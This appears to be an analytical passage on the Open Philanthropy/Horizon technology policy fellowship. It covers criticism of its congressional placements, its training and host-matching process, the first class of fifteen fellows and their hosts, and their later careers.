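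The host offices mostly stressed supervision. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decides policy and his AI fellow always works under senior aides. The House Science Committee said its policy staff directed its fellow. Senator Todd Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy. A spokesperson for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for advanced AI, would not say whether his fellow was helping with the plan. Supervision limits what a fellow can do alone, but an office without its own expert may struggle to tell when a fellow's advice is one-sided.

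Zwetsloot agreed that fellowships were a second-best solution. Ideally, he said, government offices would have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. He hoped that programs like his would one day be unnecessary.

Think tanks raise a different problem because the congressional rules do not apply to them. By 2021, Open Philanthropy had given grants of $55 million and $42 million to CSET, one of the two think tanks it had named as possible hosts. CSET said it kept full control over its research and recommendations.

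### Renewed criticism in 2025

The Washington Examiner covered the subject again in 2025, focusing on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to countries such as China. Many effective altruists support these limits. According to Horizon's published profiles, one fellow had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department.

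The newspaper also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defense bill. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act.

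Horizon repeated its earlier defense and added that its fellows and donors cover the ideological spectrum. The Examiner counted nine fellows whom Horizon had placed with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones. A person close to Horizon said that some fellows were skeptical of export controls and of effective altruism, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

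The evidence about Banks is weak. Many national security conservatives support export controls for their own reasons, and a senator who already supported them might well have asked for a fellow who knew about chips. The two profiles are better evidence, since they show fellows working directly on a policy that many in their funder's movement favored. Both fellows received offers to stay in government. The Examiner treated this as a sign of Horizon's lasting influence, while in 2021 Muehlhauser had presented such careers as one of the program's goals.

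## Training, matching and the first class of fellows

The applicants whom Open Philanthropy chose in late 2021 were only finalists. They became fellows once an agency, a congressional office or a think tank agreed to take them. Before that they had to complete policy training and then find a host, with the organizers' help. Open Philanthropy planned the following dates:

| Stage | Think tanks and executive branch | Congress |
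|---|---|---|
| Training | January to March 2022, part-time and mostly remote | January 2022, full-time in Washington |
| Matching | March and April 2022, remote | February 2022, in Washington |
| Start of placement | Spring or summer 2022 | February 2022 |

Congressional finalists could also train in June and match in July, but Open Philanthropy preferred people who could start in January.

### The training

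The curriculum was meant to help finalists improve their writing, communication and analysis, learn about the government institutions and interest groups in their field, and work out which offices might suit them. The search for a host therefore began during the training.

Finalists for think tanks and the executive branch would train for about seven hours a week over eight weeks, through readings, online talks and interactive sessions. They would also spend one weekend together in Washington. The schedule was light enough for someone to keep a full-time job or stay in a degree program.

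Congressional finalists would train 40 hours a week for three weeks in Washington with a partner organization, about twice as much training as the others would get. Open Philanthropy paid them from the start because they had to move to the city and be free all day.

The first class trained for longer than planned. In an Effective Altruism Forum reminder to apply for the second round, Joan (presumably Joan Gass, Horizon's co-founder) wrote that the 15 fellows had received ten weeks of training sessions "together." If that is literally true, the two congressional fellows joined the others for at least some sessions, although the plan had put them on a separate schedule.

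Open Philanthropy made ten weeks the standard length of the part-time course in the second round, at seven to ten hours a week, and added a remote weekend near the start. This increased the course from about 56 hours to between 70 and 100, not counting the weekends. Open Philanthropy did not explain the change, but the organizers presumably found eight weeks too short.

### Finding a host

After the training, the organizers met each finalist one-on-one to discuss which hosts would fit their skills and interests. They introduced finalists to current and former staff at those hosts, gave feedback on writing samples and other application materials, and coached them for interviews. Once a finalist had a shortlist, the organizers introduced them to the hiring managers and helped with the host's paperwork.

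The introductions were probably the most valuable part, because a newcomer can get interview coaching in many places but will struggle to get a reply from a hiring manager at the Department of Defense.

Finalists still had to find a host that would accept them. Those in the think tank and executive branch tracks had two months after training to do so, and those in the congressional track had three weeks. Anyone without a host by then had to leave the program. The two-month limit applied only to the host's acceptance, so the job could start later, which left time for formalities such as a security clearance.

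Most finalists who failed to find a host would have lost only some evenings and a weekend, since they could keep their jobs or studies until a host accepted them. Congressional finalists risked more, because by the end of the search they would have moved to Washington, probably given up a job, and received about six weeks' pay. But their odds of being placed also looked best, because the partner organization had placed all of the "dozens of people" it had trained.

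Open Philanthropy could not guarantee anyone a place, but it expected "an overwhelming majority" of finalists to find one, citing its conversations with prospective hosts and the demand for TechCongress and AAAS fellows. The TechCongress figure is stronger evidence than the AAAS figure because it counts actual offers rather than expressions of interest, which may never lead to offers.

Both figures come from Congress, where only two of the 15 fellows worked. Open Philanthropy gave no comparable numbers for think tanks or federal agencies, so its optimism about the other 13 was based mostly on its conversations with hosts.

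### The unnamed congressional partner

Open Philanthropy did not name the partner that trained its congressional fellows on either version of the program page. TechCongress is the most likely candidate. Its 39 fellows fit the description "dozens," whereas AAAS had 30 in a single year. TechCongress also started classes in January and June 2022, the same months in which Open Philanthropy offered training.

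A post by TechCongress (2026) describes a three-week orientation in January 2026, followed by interviews with congressional offices in February and March. Its photographs show Horizon fellows alongside TechCongress fellows on a tour of Capitol Hill and at an event where fellows met staff from prospective offices. Horizon may have kept TechCongress as a partner when it took over the program.

This evidence does not prove that TechCongress trained the first class. TechCongress lists 20 fellows for its two 2022 classes, and neither of Open Philanthropy's congressional fellows, Max Katz and Julia Pan, is among them. The list includes Julie Lin, who worked for Senator Martin Heinrich, who also hosted Katz. The absence of Katz and Pan is weak evidence that TechCongress didn't train them, because it could have trained another organization's fellows without counting them as its own.

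The 2026 orientation gives an idea of what three weeks of congressional training can cover. In the first week, fellows learned how a bill becomes law and what each committee is responsible for. In the second, they practiced writing memos and planning hearings, and former fellows took them through real work on data privacy and algorithmic accountability. They spent the last few days preparing to approach offices.

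### Who the first fellows were and where they worked

All 15 finalists found a host. Ten went to think tanks (four as junior fellows), three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. The table follows the list Open Philanthropy published in 2022.

| Fellow | Field | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Aurelia Attal-Juncqua | Biosecurity | Center for Health Security |
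| Jassi Pannu | Biosecurity | Center for Health Security |
| Di Cooke | AI | Center for Strategic and International Studies |
| Joseph Keller | AI | Brookings Institution |
| Siddarth Srinivasan | AI | Brookings Institution |
| Matt O'Shaughnessy | AI | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
| Hadrien Pouget (junior) | AI | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
| Krystal Jackson (junior) | AI | Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
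| Michael Yang (junior) | AI | Center for Democracy and Technology |
| Shayna Korol (junior) | Biosecurity | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Lisa Einstein | AI | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Jess Rogers | Biosecurity | Department of Defense, policy office |
| Katarina Watney | Biosecurity | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Max Katz | AI | Senator Martin Heinrich |
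| Julia Pan | AI | Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science |

Open Philanthropy announced that the fellows were starting "this summer," so Katz and Pan probably started after February, the month it had preferred for congressional fellows.

Of the fellows, Katz best fit the usual image of a technologist in such a program. He had a doctorate in physics and had worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA, where he helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers for research. In Heinrich's office he supported the senator's work on technology and energy, as well as the Senate AI Caucus. Although he was an AI fellow with a technical background, he also covered energy policy, a mix that Open Philanthropy had warned congressional applicants to expect.

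Einstein joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure from attack. She had been studying for two master's degrees at Stanford, in computer science and international policy, and had led a research team on disruptive technologies for H.R. McMaster, a retired general. Before that, she taught physics in Guinea with the Peace Corps and danced professionally.

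Watney had worked on biological and chemical threats as a government contractor, then run training in reducing nuclear threats at the nonprofit CRDF Global. She spent her fellowship in the health department's Coordination Operations and Response Element.

Keller, at Brookings, already had a long policy career. He had been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation and then a senior director of congressional and federal relations at the American Psychological Association, where his work included AI. Although he hardly needed an introduction to Washington, a second fellowship could give him a new specialty and time to publish.

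At least seven of the 15 fellows had already worked in or for government or at policy organizations, although Open Philanthropy had expected most fellows to have no policy experience. Jackson had previously been a fellow on the same CSET project that now hosted her. The newcomers included Katz and Srinivasan, a doctoral student in computer science.

Some think tank fellows had other commitments. Cooke and Srinivasan were finishing doctorates, and Attal-Juncqua was a part-time doctoral student. Open Philanthropy described Pannu as a resident physician who was seeing patients at Stanford, in California, although it required fellows to work full-time and live in Washington. She may have paused her residency or arranged an exception.

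Ten of the fifteen fellows spent their placements at think tanks, and only five worked in the government. The think tank fellows would have to enter government later to have the government careers the organizers hoped for.

### What full placement shows

Placing all 15 finalists is a good result, but the sample is small. If each finalist had independently had a 90 percent chance of finding a host, all 15 would still have succeeded about one time in five. Horizon's later record makes luck a less likely explanation. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a call for applicants that closed in August 2025, still advertised a "100% placement success rate."

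The organizers had also chosen finalists with hosts in mind, as their approach to the degree requirement showed. This would raise the placement rate even without coaching and introductions, so the rate alone is not enough to tell how much those helped.

The fellows cost their hosts very little, because outside money covered their pay and Open Philanthropy also gave grants to some of the hosts. Full placement shows that enough offices thought a fellow was worth a desk and some supervision, but not that they would have paid a salary. Stronger evidence of a fellow's value would be a host later spending its own money to keep them, which appears to have happened at least twice.

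### Later careers

According to CISA, her host agency, Einstein became executive director of its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee in 2022, the year her fellowship began, and the agency's senior advisor for AI in 2023. In August 2024 CISA made her its first chief AI officer. Its director, Jen Easterly, said Einstein had been "central" to the agency's response to the rapid advances in AI.

She held that post for about six months. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025) reported that she resigned in February 2025, during the Trump administration's mass layoffs. She was still a probationary employee, but a person familiar with the matter said she chose to leave and had turned down the government's deferred resignation offer. CISA had been about to hire around five more people for her AI team, but the layoffs and a federal hiring freeze prevented it from doing so. The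 French-American Foundation's *Lisa Einstein*, an undated biography written after she left, describes her as advising research at a Stanford laboratory.

Her career is the clearest success in the class by the program's own standard. She went from graduate school to leading a federal agency's work on AI in about two years, and her later work advising research also fits Muehlhauser's broad definition of success. But her career also shows how little control a fellowship has over what happens next, since a change of administration ended the expansion of her team.

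Pan very probably stayed in Congress. In October 2023, an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee told Bordelon that the committee had since hired its AI fellow full-time. The aide did not name the fellow, but Pan had been the only member of the first class on that committee. The organizers had hoped for something close to this, since a permanent job would let her keep working on technology after the outside funding ended.

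Katz is harder to trace. Bordelon reported in the same article that Heinrich, one of Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, had a Horizon fellow working on AI. Photographs showed that fellow at the Senate's AI Insight Forum in September 2023, a closed meeting of senators, researchers and technology executives. Heinrich's office evidently still wanted a fellow. This one could have been Katz in a second year, but Bordelon did not name the fellow, and Horizon had placed another class by then.

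By late 2025, TechCongress had placed more than 130 fellows in Congress, and by its own count 35 of them, or about a quarter, had gone on to full-time jobs as congressional staff. If Pan was the fellow whom the Commerce Committee hired, at least one of Open Philanthropy's two congressional fellows did the same, but two people are far too few to show whether its program did better.

There is also no comparison group, so nobody can say how many of the 15 would have found similar jobs without the fellowship. Einstein already had a strong record in technology policy at Stanford and might have joined CISA anyway. Keller had been working in Washington for years. The organizers could have followed the applicants who narrowly missed selection and compared their careers with the fellows', but with only 15 fellows, they could have detected only a very large effect.
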